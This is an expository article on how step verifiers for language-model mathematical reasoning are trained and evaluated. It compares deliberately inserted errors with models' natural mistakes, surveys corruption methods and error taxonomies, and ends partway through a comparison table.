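# Inserted errors and natural mistakes in language model mathematical reasoning

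## Steps, mistakes and step verifiers

A large language model is a program that continues a text one word, or part of a word, at a time. When given a mathematics problem, it usually writes out its working before it states an answer. Researchers call this working a solution, a reasoning trace or a chain of thought. Each step in a solution makes one inference or one calculation, and is usually a sentence or a short paragraph.

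Take a small problem: how many integers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 4 or by 6? A correct solution has four steps.

1. There are 25 multiples of 4.
2. There are 16 multiples of 6.
3. Steps 1 and 2 both counted the multiples of 12, and there are 8 of those.
4. The total is 25 + 16 − 8 = 33.

Step 3 is there because a number such as 24 turns up among the multiples of 4 and again among the multiples of 6.

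The division of a solution into steps is a convention, and it affects every later measurement. For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained a model at OpenAI to start a new line for each step. Other models break their paragraphs erratically. *ProcessBench* tests how well programs find mistakes in mathematical solutions, and for it Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had a second model re-divide each solution into logically complete pieces before anyone judged it. If steps 3 and 4 above shared a paragraph, a program that pointed to that paragraph would get credit for a mistake in either.

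### The first error

The first error in a solution is its earliest wrong step. One ProcessBench problem asks for the integer n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. Qwen2-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, begins well: it recalls that cosine repeats every 360 degrees and reduces 568° to 208°. Its third step then applies the rule cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which is false, since the right-hand side needs a minus sign. That is the first error. The fourth step turns cos(−28°) into cos 28°, a valid move from a false starting point. (The answer is 152.)

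Zheng and colleagues consider it debatable whether a step that builds on an earlier mistake is right or wrong, so ProcessBench scores only the earliest error. Lightman and colleagues also stopped their training labels at the first incorrect step. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a test that uses solutions by leading models of 2025 to Olympiad-level problems, is stricter and counts a step that derives from a mistake as a mistake itself.

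A natural error, such as the cosine slip, is one that a model makes on its own while solving a problem. An inserted error is one that a person or program deliberately puts into a correct solution. For example, changing only step 4 of the counting solution to 25 + 16 − 8 = 35 gives a solution with one inserted error.

### Why the final answer is not enough

For many problems, a program can check the final answer against a known one with very little computation. But a solution can reach the right answer through bad reasoning, and on harder problems this happens often. ProcessBench uses four public problem sets that are common in research on step checking. For each set, Zheng and colleagues had experts read solutions by twelve open models from the Qwen and LLaMA families. The last column below gives the share of solutions with a *correct* final answer in which the experts still found a wrong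 step.

| Problem set | Difficulty | Average steps in an erroneous solution | Right answer, wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Grade-school problems | 5.3 | 3.5% |
| MATH | High-school competition problems | 6.8 | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | Olympiad-level problems | 8.9 | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | Olympiad-level problems; the lowest scores for most verifiers in ProcessBench | 8.6 | 51.8% |

The percentages are for models from 2024 and earlier, and stronger models may do better on the same problems. But all twelve models produced more of these hidden errors as the problems got harder. Pandit and colleagues class GSM8K and MATH as easy and the other two as hard.

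### Process reward models and critics

A step verifier is any model that judges whether each step of a solution is correct. There are two main forms.

A process reward model, or PRM, outputs a number for each step. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, write the score of step t as

r_t = σ(f_θ(x, s_1 … s_t)),

where x is the problem, s_1 to s_t are the steps so far, f_θ is a neural network with adjustable parameters θ, and σ squeezes the network's output into the range between 0 and 1. The score therefore depends on the problem and on everything up to and including step t. To find the first error, one picks a threshold and takes the earliest step whose score falls below it. Suppose a PRM gives the four steps of the counting solution, with its last line changed to 35, the scores 0.98, 0.96, 0.90 and 0.20. With a threshold of 0.5, the PRM has located the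 error in step 4.

The same scores can rank whole solutions. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the step scores in each solution and treated the product as the probability that every step is correct. In the invented example, the product is about 0.17, but it would be 0.82 if the last step had scored 0.97. They sampled many solutions to each problem and kept the one with the highest product. On recent school science and mathematics exam questions, the solution chosen from 100 samples was right 72.9% of the time. The figure was 63.8% when an otherwise similar model trained only on final answers made the choice, and 61.3% for a majority vote among the samples. Developers also use PRM scores as rewards when they train the model that writes the solutions.

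A critic is a general language model prompted or trained to find errors and explain them in words, which shows a reader reasoning that a score alone would not. In ProcessBench, the prompt contains the problem and the solution in numbered paragraphs, and the critic must return the number of the earliest wrong paragraph, or −1 if it finds none. When QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from Alibaba, received the cosine solution, it wrote several paragraphs questioning the third step, tried the rule on an angle of 30 degrees, got two values with opposite signs, and returned the correct paragraph number.

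The two forms overlap, since some PRMs now write a critique first and then turn it into a score. Critics have also gained ground. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, argue that a specialised verifier built on last year's model goes out of date quickly, because models get better at checking mathematics as they get better at doing it. Results from *Hard2Verify* partly support this. A 72-billion-parameter PRM was worse at locating first errors than Qwen3-30B-A3B, a general model less than half its size, but better than many other general models.

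### Why verifiers need wrong steps

Training a PRM usually amounts to teaching it to sort steps into correct and incorrect, as *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025) puts it. A negative is a training example with the label "wrong". The need for negatives is visible in the standard training loss, the quantity that training tries to make small. For a step with score r and label y (1 for correct, 0 for wrong), the loss is

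−y log r − (1 − y) log(1 − r).

A score of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 on a correct step and 2.30 on a wrong step. If the training data contain only correct steps, y is always 1, the second term vanishes, and the model minimizes the loss by outputting 1 for every step. Such a model would fit its training data perfectly but be useless as a verifier, because it would score wrong steps the same as correct ones.

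*On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) gives a theoretical answer to which negative examples a verifier needs. All the correct solutions to a problem can be arranged as a tree, in which solutions share a path until they differ. Any wrong solution must leave this tree at some step, so a verifier that rejects each departure from the tree rejects each wrong solution, whatever comes afterwards. It therefore suffices to collect, at each branching point, examples made of a correct opening and one next step that is not in the tree. The scheme assumes that one has the whole tree, which nobody has for a hard problem, but it explains why a correct opening followed by a single bad step is a natural training example.

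The choice of bad steps matters a good deal in practice. Lightman and colleagues mainly sent human labellers solutions that reached a wrong answer but scored highly under their current PRM, because the PRM had to be mistaken somewhere in them. In a smaller-scale simulation, this selection needed about 2.6 times less data than labelling at random. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) argues that steps borrowed from unrelated problems are too easy to reject, and that artificially altered steps can carry superficial traces that a model learns to exploit instead of the mathematics. It instead creates bad steps by taking a later step from the same solution and presenting it too early, as if "25 + 16 − 8 = 33" came straight after step 1.

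### The appeal of corruption

Natural errors are plentiful, but finding them takes a lot of human work or computation. Lightman and colleagues paid people to produce PRM800K, a set of 800,000 step labels on solutions to MATH problems. Pisano and Navigli (2026), in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, call that process time-consuming and difficult to scale, and note that labellers only had to agree with reference labels a little over 75% of the time to qualify. Harder mathematics takes more work. *Hard2Verify* required more than 500 hours of human work for 1,860 steps, or at least 16 minutes a step. Automatic labelling replaces the human work with computation, and Zhou and colleagues cite one pipeline that used an estimated 17 billion tokens (words or parts of words) from the model that acted as judge.

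Corrupting a correct solution avoids nearly all of this. Whoever changes 33 to 35 in the counting solution knows, without reading the result, that the first error is an addition slip in step 4 and that steps 1 to 3 are still correct. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) rely on this in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, where the altered step is easy to confirm as wrong because the correct one is available. One correct solution also yields many negatives, since a program can alter any of its steps in several ways, and the person writing the program decides how many errors of each type the training set contains.

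That control is also the reason for suspicion. The types and places of the errors reflect what the designer thought of.

### How to score a verifier

The usual measure for step verifiers is first-error F1. It starts from two separate accuracies. One is the share of erroneous solutions in which the verifier names the exact first error. The other is the share of error-free solutions that the verifier passes as entirely correct. First-error F1 is their harmonic mean:

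F1 = 2 × (accuracy on erroneous) × (accuracy on correct) ÷ (sum of the two accuracies).

For a real case, take Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K, a PRM that Zheng and colleagues made by training a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on PRM800K. Pisano and Navigli report that on the Omni-MATH part of ProcessBench it found the first error in 29.8% of erroneous solutions and passed 86.1% of correct ones. So

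F1 = 2 × 29.8 × 86.1 ÷ (29.8 + 86.1) = 5131.6 ÷ 115.9 = 44.3.

The original ProcessBench table has 86.3 for the second accuracy, but F1 still rounds to 44.3. An ordinary average would have given 58.0, which is too high for a verifier that misses or misplaces seven errors in ten.

The gap between the ordinary average and F1 widens as the two accuracies move apart. A verifier that passes every solution scores 0 on the erroneous ones and 100 on the correct ones, so its average is 50 and its F1 is 0. F1 can never exceed twice the lower accuracy, however high the other one is. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, prompted as a critic on Omni-MATH, came close to this extreme. It scored 0.9 on erroneous solutions and 98.3 on correct ones, for an F1 of 1.8. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had the opposite problem. It rejected almost everything and scored 32.0 on erroneous solutions and 0.8 on correct ones, for an F1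 of 1.6.

Plain accuracy over all solutions would be an even worse measure, because it depends on the proportion of correct solutions. The Omni-MATH part of ProcessBench has 759 erroneous solutions and 241 correct ones, and the GSM8K part has 207 and 193. A verifier that passed every solution would score 24% on the first and 48% on the second, though it would find no errors in either.

Step verifiers are more often too lenient than too strict. Pandit and colleagues compared critics from strongest to weakest and found that accuracy on wrong steps fell towards zero while accuracy on correct steps rose towards 100%. Zhou and colleagues found that when Qwen3-8B is too lenient, its written check repeats the faulty calculation without redoing it. When it is too strict, it treats a minor point of style as an error.

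This score differs from the usual F1, which combines precision and recall, so Pandit and colleagues rename it "Balanced F1". It also gives no credit for rejecting the wrong step. On the counting solution with 35 in its last line, a verifier that rejects step 3 gets zero, the same as one that accepts every step, even though the first verifier detected that something was wrong.

### Inserted and natural errors

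Anyone who trains a verifier on corrupted solutions assumes that skill at spotting inserted errors carries over, at least in part, to natural ones. So does anyone who takes a high score on a test made of corrupted solutions as a sign that a verifier is ready for real ones. Pandit and colleagues doubt that such a score shows a verifier is ready, because inserted errors may not resemble the errors that models make.

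A verifier may also miss natural mistakes because it is built from a model similar to the one that made them. A model writes a false rule about cosines because the rule was a likely continuation at that point in the problem, and a similar model may rate it just as likely. Zhou and colleagues cite several studies in which verifiers wrongly accept flawed solutions by themselves or by models of the same family. An altered digit is not a likely continuation in this way. Wu and colleagues trained small models to notice and repair inserted errors. In most of their tests, the models did much worse on errors made by a model of the same kind, even though the inserted errors covered nearly all of that model's own mistakes.

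## How correct solutions are corrupted to make wrong steps

Take a correct solution with steps s_1, …, s_n. Step-local corruption picks a position i and puts a wrong step s_i′ where s_i stood. The problem and all the earlier steps stay as they were:

s_1, …, s_(i−1), s_i → s_1, …, s_(i−1), s_i′

Each step before i gets the label 1, and step i gets 0. A program can delete the steps after i (the tail), leave them unchanged, or replace them with new ones that build on the mistake.

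The label 0 is correct only if the steps before i are correct and s_i′ does not follow from them. Changing 33 to 35 in the counting solution meets the second condition. But a language model asked to alter the same line might break it by writing "8 of the 16 multiples of 6 are not multiples of 4, so the total is 25 + 8 = 33", which is worded very differently but is still correct.

Whoever builds the training set must also decide which positions to corrupt, which kinds of error to make and in what proportions, how many errors to put in each solution, and how to produce the wrong steps. These can come from a hand-made rule, a language model, or a formal solver such as a planner, and the choice of source largely determines how much one can know about the labels.

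### Rules

In *Deductive Beam Search*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) train a small verifier that helps a language model choose its next step as it solves a problem. For each correct step in their training data, a program makes three wrong ones. In their example, Randy spends $10 on lunch and then a quarter of his remaining money on a $5 ice cream cone, and the task is to find how much he had at first. The correct step is that he had 5 × 4 = 20 dollars after lunch.

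| Kind of wrong step | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding error | Replace a number on the left of the equation with another number from the context, or with a random one | Randy has 10 × 4 = 40 dollars after lunch |
| Logic error | Substitute a later step of the same solution | Randy had 20 + 10 = 30 dollars at first |
| Irrelevant step | Substitute a random step from anywhere in the dataset | Someone eats 65 black cookies, since 1/2 × 130 = 65 |

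The grounding error is the subtle one, because its arithmetic is correct (10 × 4 is 40). It uses the wrong quantity, since 10 was the price of lunch. The cookie step is much easier to reject, because a verifier only has to detect the change of subject.

The logic error is an odd case, because Randy really did have 30 dollars at first. The step is wrong only in the sense that nothing so far has established the 20. A reader who does 5 × 4 in their head could reasonably accept it, so the label means "too early" and not "false". Zhu and colleagues use a training loss that suits this. If s is the verifier's score for the correct step and s_1′, s_2′ and s_3′ are its scores for the three wrong ones, the loss is

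the sum over k = 1, 2, 3 of α_k × (m_k − (s − s_k′)),

where m_k is a margin and α_k is a weight for each kind of error. The loss falls as the gap between the correct step and its rivals grows. Training therefore needs the correct step to be better than each replacement, which is a weaker demand than that each replacement be false.

Number swaps can also fail to create an error. In another problem from the same work, James runs 3 sprints of 60 metres, 3 times a week, and a correct step says that he runs 60 × 3 = 180 metres a day. A program that replaces the 3 with "another number from the context" may pick the other 3, which leaves the step unchanged. One line of code can catch this, but it is harder to get around the limited range of errors that rules can produce. Zhu and colleagues chose arithmetic because ordinary language is hard to edit by rule, and a number swap cannot produce errors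 like the cosine slip in ProcessBench, where the model lost a minus sign from an identity.

They concede that the rule-made steps are less diverse than the mistakes a verifier has to catch in use, so they add a second stage. Llama2-7b, a fairly weak model they picked because it would make many different mistakes, writes ten candidate next steps for the opening of a solution. The first-stage verifier scores all ten, and the one with the sharpest drop in score replaces the number swap. This adds wording and mistakes that a real model produces, but the label is no longer certain, because nobody has confirmed that the chosen step is wrong. The only evidence against it is a low score from a verifier trained on rule-made errors.

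An earlier project used a wider range of rules. Golovneva, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *ROSCOE*, designed automatic scores for step-by-step reasoning and needed solutions with known faults to test them on. They first read model-written reasoning from five datasets and sorted the faults into nine types:

- arithmetic errors
- facts that do not match the problem
- invented information
- missing steps
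- steps that contradict each other
- missing common-sense knowledge
- redundancy
- repetition
- bad grammar

They then used programs to corrupt correct solutions. The programs remove, shuffle, swap or negate steps, insert random numbers or operations, shuffle the existing numbers or operations, and add grammatical errors.

Some of these work well as step-local corruptions. Turning the minus sign in the counting solution into a plus gives 25 + 16 + 8 = 49, which makes step 4 wrong. Swapping steps 1 and 2, however, does no harm, because the multiples of 4 and 6 can be counted in either order. Deleting step 3 leaves the 8 unexplained, but the three remaining sentences are true, so there is no false sentence to mark. A grammatical error doesn't change the mathematics. These problems matter less for Golovneva and colleagues, who wanted to see whether a score for the whole text drops when the text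 gets worse. But a step verifier needs a correct label on each step, so much of this data would be unusable for it as it stands.

### Language models as saboteurs

A language model can write errors that no swap rule would produce. Li, Luo and Du (2024), in *FG-PRM*, leave out ROSCOE's grammar, redundancy and repetition types and use six kinds of error, which they call hallucinations. The examples below are theirs. The last column gives the share of 50 inserted errors of each kind that passed a manual check.

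| Kind of error | What the step does | Example | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context inconsistency | Misquotes the problem | The user gave away 2 apples and the step says 3 | 88% |
| Logical inconsistency | Clashes with an earlier step | A week has 7 days, and the step multiplies by 6 | 92% |
| Instruction inconsistency | Ignores what the problem asks for | The problem wants a fraction and the step gives 0.25 | 96% |
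| Calculation error | Computes wrongly | 2 × (4 + 3) = 16 | 98% |
| Factual inconsistency | Contradicts a known fact | The capital of Australia is Sydney | 92% |
| Fabrication | Cites something nobody can verify | Atlantis has 1.2 million people | 100% |

Some of these look out of place in mathematics, but Li and colleagues defend them with examples such as a wrong conversion from miles to kilometres or an appeal to a non-existent "Euler's Third Theorem".

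They start from step-by-step solutions to 800 problems from GSM8K, a grade-school set, and 800 from MATH, a competition set. They expand each group to 12,000 examples, with equal numbers of each kind of corruption. Each problem set therefore has about 2,000 examples of each kind, and about 15 corrupted versions of each source solution.

A language model first judges whether each correct step can contain a given kind of error. A calculation error needs a step with a calculation or a formula. A context inconsistency needs a step that restates information from the problem, and a logical inconsistency needs one that reuses information from an earlier step that isn't in the problem. A factual inconsistency needs a step that contains a fact about the world, such as the number of days in a week or Pythagoras' theorem. The model explains its view and then answers yes or no on a new line.

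If the answer is yes, Llama-3-70B receives the problem and the correct steps up to that point, and writes the next step with the error in it. Its prompt contains instructions for that one kind of error and two worked demonstrations with explanations. In one demonstration, Ann has 20 dollars left for 4 tops, but the false step has her buying 5, so that each costs 20 / 5 = 4 dollars. The instructions require an error that is subtle, fits the surrounding text and introduces no second error. Li and colleagues prompt for each kind of error separately so that they can set the proportions.

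They also tried GPT-4o and Claude-3.5-Sonnet as the writer. Success rates were similar, but they estimated that 12,000 examples would cost more than $400 through the paid APIs, so they kept Llama.

To pass the manual check, an inserted step had to match the intended kind of error, be plausible in context and fit the logic of the problem. Across all six kinds of error, 17 of 300 steps failed. Li and colleagues attributed the failures to source steps that contained nothing to corrupt, and to rules so strict that the model made a different kind of error.

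The failure rate of about 6% is not the rate of wrong labels, because most of the printed failures are still usable negatives, only with the wrong kind of error. In one, Llama was supposed to make a calculation error in solving |−x + 3| = 7. It wrote that it would subtract 3 but subtracted 9, which made the step false but did not fit the category. Only one printed failure would harm a verifier, because the step is correct. The problem defines a ∘ b = a^b + b and asks for (1 ∘ 2) ∘ 3. Llama was supposed to write a logically inconsistent third step, but it wrote that since 1 ∘ 2 = 3, the result is 3³ + 3 = 30, which is correct. The prompt called for a next step rather than an edit of the old one, so Llama could skip ahead to the correct answer.

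The examples printed as successes are more worrying. One of them, an instruction inconsistency, comes from a problem that asks for the distance between the centres of the inscribed and circumscribed circles of a triangle with sides 5, 12 and 13. The inserted step computes the triangle's area as (1/2) × 5 × 12 = 30. This is correct, and the correct solution needs the area three steps later. A verifier trained on this example learns to reject a valid and useful step.

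In a successful context inconsistency, the problem gives f(x) = 4x⁷ + x⁵ + 3x² − 2x + c and asks which c makes f(−1) = 0. The inserted step misquotes the function, replacing 4x⁷ + x⁵ with 4x⁵ + x³. This is an error, but it does not change the answer because every odd power of −1 is −1.

The wording of inserted steps is the other weak point. In the printed example of a fabrication that passed the plausibility check, the problem asks for a cross product, and the inserted step cites the recent discovery of a "Chrono Vector" by a Dr. Sophia Patel and adds a factor for the passage of time to the formula. A verifier can reject this step without knowing what a cross product is, and a model seems very unlikely to write it when actually trying to solve a MATH problem. So fabrication may be the least useful of the six, even though it has the highest pass rate in the table.

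Finally, any method that corrupts existing solutions also keeps the errors already in them. In one of the printed failures, the problem is to find an integer with 12 positive factors, but the "ground truth" solution computes a greatest common factor for some other problem. This mismatch may be an error in the appendix and not in the data.

### Planners

Pisano and Navigli build solutions to planning puzzles instead of corrupting mathematical ones, and use the moves as reasoning steps. In these puzzles, software can calculate exactly how good each possible move is.

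The puzzles are written in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a formal language for describing states, actions and goals. Each action is allowed only when its preconditions hold. For example, a ferry can unload a car only if the car is on board. A planning problem consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a function δ that gives the next state for each state and action, an initial state s_0 and a set of goal states G. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from s_0 to a state in G.

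A planner is a program that finds such a sequence. Pisano and Navigli use one called Fast Downward, with a search method that never overestimates the remaining distance to the goal and therefore always returns an optimal plan. The procedure for making steps is short:

1. Set the current state s to s_0.
2. Draw y random actions, including some that are impossible in s. The number y depends on the type of puzzle.
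3. Grade each action with a reward between 0 and 1, turn it into an English sentence, and add it to the dataset.
4. Find an optimal plan from s, take its first action, and update s.
5. Stop if s is in G. Otherwise return to step 2.

Only the planner's chosen move advances the puzzle, so all the moves before a graded action are optimal. This is similar to the tree scheme in *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, and it is practical here because the puzzles are small enough for the planner to test any move.

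The grading in step 3 has five levels. The example of a ferry that starts at port A and must carry a car from port B to port C shows how they differ.

| Category | Condition | Example | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-executable | The action's preconditions do not hold | Load the car while the ferry is still at A | 0.0 |
| Dead end | The goal is out of reach afterwards | None with the ferry; in the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, push a box into a corner | 0.25 |
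| Backtracking | The best plan afterwards returns to an earlier state | Sail to B, then leave again without the car | 0.5 |
| Suboptimal | The action is legal but on no optimal plan | Sail to C first, and to B from there | 0.75 |
| Optimal | The action is on at least one optimal plan | Sail straight to B | 1.0 |

The grading program checks, in order, whether the action is possible, whether the planner can still reach the goal from the new state, whether the resulting plan revisits a state, and whether the action belongs to an optimal plan.

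The resulting dataset, PDDL2PRM, has 984,974 graded steps from 14,714 problems in 11 kinds of puzzle, including block stacking, the Tower of Hanoi, sliding tiles, lifts and parcel delivery. Optimal plans average about eight actions, so there are roughly eight graded alternatives for each state along the way. Building the dataset requires only CPUs, not the GPUs needed to sample from a language model.

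Here the labels are as reliable as the software, and nobody has to judge whether a change counts as an error. The wording cannot reveal the label either, because legal and illegal voyages are described with the same sentence templates. This is an advantage over the Chrono Vector. But the templates also make the text unlike what a model writes when it solves a mathematics problem. Pisano and Navigli say that the text lacks naturalness and fluency, and for their main models they mix it with an equal amount of data from PRM800K or Math-Shepherd, a set of automatically labelled mathematical solutions.

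The reward scale combines correctness with efficiency. A non-executable action resembles an invalid inference, because the current state does not permit it. A suboptimal action is legal but slow, like a proof that is long but still valid. Backtracking from a useless case also wastes time without asserting anything false. A verifier that learns this scale may therefore give low scores to sound but roundabout solutions. The scores are also unevenly distributed, with most steps at 0, 0.5 or 1.0. Dead ends are scarce because most of the puzzles remain solvable from almost any state.

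### Checking that an error is an error

A formal solver can also test a corruption after it is made. Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, do this for chains of logical deduction. They build a correct chain backwards from its conclusion, and a symbolic prover (a program that decides whether a statement follows from given facts and rules) confirms each link. Then they corrupt a step k by altering its conclusion, applying its rule in the wrong direction, or falsifying a fact it relies on, depending on the rule.

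The prover then tests whether the altered conclusion still follows from P_k, the initial facts together with all the steps before k. If it does, Chi and Wang discard the example. A test like this would have caught both bad labels in the *FG-PRM* examples, since 30 follows from the definition of the operation and the area of the triangle follows from its sides.

It would also discard Randy's 30 dollars, which follows from the problem in a few steps. A premature step can be derivable, so derivability alone cannot show that it is out of place. To handle this, Chi and Wang check what they call structural errors separately, looking at whether the step breaks the intended direction of the rule, uses a result before the chain has reached it, or makes the chain circular.

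They then recompute the later steps from the corrupted one and turn both chains into prose with the same names and background story, so that the two versions differ as little as possible except in their reasoning. They acknowledge that their error templates may not cover the range of mistakes in open-ended reasoning, and that the method is best suited to problems with an explicit logical form. Most written mathematics lacks that form, so someone would first have to translate each step into formal language. In 2024, Zhu and colleagues still considered the general version of that task unsolved.

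### Where the errors go, and how many of each

Even when every label is right, the designer still chooses where the errors go and in what mix. Positions are usually drawn uniformly at random. For multiplication and Sudoku, Wu and colleagues leave 80% of their training solutions clean and insert one to four errors into each of the rest, drawing both the number and the positions uniformly.

When several error positions are drawn uniformly at random, the first error tends to fall early in the solution. If k different positions are drawn from n steps, the first is on average at step (n + 1) / (k + 1). In a ten-step solution, that is step 5.5 for one error and step 2.2 for four, and the average over one to four errors is about step 3.5. This does little harm in the data of Wu and colleagues, where a correction immediately follows each error. It would matter for a verifier trained on first errors,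 because many of its examples would go wrong near the start.

The other methods place errors differently. The planner produces the same number of alternatives at every state along the plan, whether early or late. Zhu and colleagues make one wrong step of each kind for each correct step, except that the last step of a solution cannot have their logic error because there is no later step to borrow. In the FG-PRM data, an error's position depends on which steps passed the yes-or-no test, and calculation errors occur mostly in steps that contain calculations.

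The mix of error types is also a design choice. The six types in FG-PRM have equal shares, so instruction inconsistency and fabrication together make up a third of the data, although Li and colleagues describe both as less frequent than calculation errors in mathematics. Equal shares do guarantee enough examples of rare mistakes. To match real solutions, a designer would need to know how often models make each kind of mistake without being prompted to.

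## What kinds of mistakes language models make in mathematics

Nobody can count how often models make each kind of mistake without first deciding what the kinds are. For ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues gave their expert annotators four, which the counting problem can illustrate:

- Mathematical errors are wrong calculations, wrong algebra or misused formulas, such as 25 + 16 − 8 = 35.
- Logical errors are invalid deductions or unwarranted assumptions, such as concluding that a number divisible by 4 and by 6 must be divisible by 24.
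- Conceptual errors are misunderstandings of a mathematical idea or of the problem, such as reading "by 4 or by 6" as "by both 4 and 6".
- Completeness errors are missing conditions, constraints or justifications, such as adding 25 and 16 without allowing for the multiples of 12.

Zheng and colleagues offered the list only as a guide and encouraged the annotators to go beyond it, using their own expertise. They did not ask for the type of each error because they considered classifying errors this way intractable. The cosine slip, cos θ = cos(180° − θ), for example, is both a mathematical error, because it misuses a formula, and a conceptual one, because it reflects a misunderstanding of how the cosine behaves. ProcessBench therefore records the position of every first error but does not show how common each type is.

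Some researchers have sorted errors into categories they wrote themselves, and others have asked language models to explain wrong solutions and then grouped the explanations.

### Categories that people wrote

Li and colleagues adapted the six kinds of error in FG-PRM from an existing classification of hallucinations in language models generally, rather than deriving them from wrong mathematical solutions. They refined the classification in a pilot with five researchers in language processing. They divide the six kinds according to where a reader would find the evidence against a step. Context, logical and instruction inconsistencies clash with the problem or with earlier steps, so a reader can identify them from the text alone. Identifying calculation errors, factual inconsistencies and fabrications requires something outside the text, such as a calculator or an atlas. The scheme therefore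 groups arithmetic errors such as 2 × (4 + 3) = 16 with false factual claims such as Sydney being the capital of Australia.

Ding, Ma and Yan (2024), in *Logic Contrastive Reasoning with Lightweight Large Language Model for Math Word Problems*, use four kinds. They studied models with fewer than 10 billion parameters on simple word problems, and their examples are correspondingly simple:

- A comprehension error mistakes what the problem asks for. The question is how many push-ups and crunches David did, and the solution works out Zachary's.
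- A calculation error gets the arithmetic wrong, as in 244 × 146 = 35,232 (it is 35,624).
- A formula error is a mismatch between words and formula. Two fifths of 200 students are boys, and the solution computes 200 × (1 − 2/5) = 120 boys.
- A logic error is confused reasoning that doesn't fit the problem. Asked how many more books than action figures are on a shelf, the solution subtracts the 5 figures from all 12 items and answers 7, which is just the number of books.

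The most detailed list of this type is in Yoshida, Nishida and Nishida (2026), *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models*. They ran Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a 2024 model from Meta, on the 5,000 MATH test problems and read its solutions to 583 problems where its final answer was wrong. They started with broad groups from earlier studies, dropped subject-specific ones such as "geometric errors", and grouped similar mistakes into 21 classes in five groups. They did this by hand because earlier work had found that even strong models classify errors poorly on hard problems.

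Yoshida and colleagues give an example in which a friend has at least 200 eggs. Packing the eggs in twelves leaves one over, and so does packing them in thirteens. The model reasoned that the number must be one more than a multiple of 156 and answered 157. The arithmetic is correct, but 157 is less than 200, and the smallest number that works is 313. They class this mistake as ignoring a condition in the problem.

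### Categories from models' explanations

In *Can LLMs Learn from Previous Mistakes?*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2024) showed Google's PaLM2 its own wrong answers alongside the correct ones and asked it to explain its mistakes. They extracted keywords from the replies, used a language model to merge them into broader categories, and adjusted the categories by hand. The final categories for arithmetic problems were calculation, numeric and logical errors.

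This kind of explanation depends on the reference answer being correct. In an example from outside mathematics, the question was which meridian crosses Europe, Africa, Asia and three oceans or seas. The dataset's answer was the Cimarron meridian, a surveying line in Oklahoma, and PaLM2 had answered the 180th meridian. PaLM2 then wrote a fluent paragraph on why its answer was a serious misunderstanding of geography, but did not point out that the dataset's answer was also wrong.

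Singha Roy, Baral and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs understand Math?*, used a similar method on MATH with four models: GPT-4o, Gemini-1.5-Flash, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mixtral-8x22B. Each model compared its wrong solution with the correct one and listed the points where the reasoning diverged. A program turned those points into vectors and clustered them, which produced seven labels:

- complete misunderstanding of the question
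- partial misunderstanding
- incorrect method (a correct formula that has nothing to do with the question)
- incorrectly applied method (the right formula, used wrongly)
- calculation error
- incoherent output, such as endlessly repeated characters
- no solution

The last two describe a whole output and not a wrong step, so they are of little use for training a step verifier. Singha Roy and colleagues needed the labels for their MAPLE score, which rates how badly a solution goes wrong. A second model attaches labels to each faulty step. If label l occurs f_l times and has a penalty weight w_l, taken from a survey in which people ranked the labels by severity, then the error rate is

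e = Σ w_l log(1 + f_l) ÷ Σ w_l,

and the score is tanh(e · v / r), where v is the validity of the solution and r its redundancy. They intend the score to fall with validity and rise with redundancy, but the formula as printed does the opposite. They also report no counts for the separate labels, so their work gives a list of mistakes without showing which ones are common.

*Error Classification of Large Language Models on Math Word Problems* (Sun, Yin and colleagues, 2025) has the largest collection of this kind. Fifteen models, from the 6-billion-parameter ChatGLM3 to OpenAI's o1-mini, each wrote ten solutions to every problem in four sets: SVAMP (elementary word problems), GSM8K, MATH and AQuA (multiple-choice algebra). After removing solutions that differed from the reference only in form, the researchers had 304,865 wrong ones. They gave GPT-4o each wrong solution with the problem and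 its correct answer. GPT-4o explained what had gone wrong and summarised the causes in a few short phrases that left out the details of the problem. The researchers then converted the phrases to vectors, grouped them with k-means, a standard clustering method, and used three statistical tests in sequence to narrow the number of groups to 39.

Some of the 39 groups are narrow, such as getting a least common multiple wrong or assuming that overlapping events are independent. Others are very broad, such as misunderstanding the problem's requirements. The second-largest group for GPT-3.5-turbo, "Lack of verification for final answer", describes a missing precaution rather than a mistake, since an unchecked answer can be correct.

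An error in one of the worked examples in GPT-4o's prompt is another reason for caution. The example solution simplifies −3(1 + 4i) + i(−2 − i) and makes its first error in step 2, where it expands the second term as −2i + i² instead of −2i − i². The sample explanation, which GPT-4o was supposed to imitate, places the mistake in step 3, where the solution adds up its terms correctly. Even so, when people checked samples of GPT-4o's analyses, they accepted between 85% and 99% of them, depending on the model analyzed and the problem set. The lowest figure was for o1-mini, a strong model, on MATH, the hardest set.

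### The categories side by side

The next table sorts the main categories into five kinds of mistake. Some entries could also fit in a neighbouring column. A dash means the scheme has no category for that kind.

| Scheme | Calculation slips | Flawed logic | Unjustified leaps | Misread problems | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues, 4 kinds | Mathematical | Logical | Logical (unwarranted assumption) or completeness (missing justification) | Conceptual | Completeness |
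| Li and colleagues, 6 | Calculation error | Logical inconsistency | – | Context inconsistency; instruction inconsistency | – |
| Ding and colleagues, 4 | Calculation | Logic; formula | – | Comprehension | – |
| Singha Roy and colleagues, 7 | Calculation error | Incorrect method; incorrectly applied method | – | Complete or partial misunderstanding | – |
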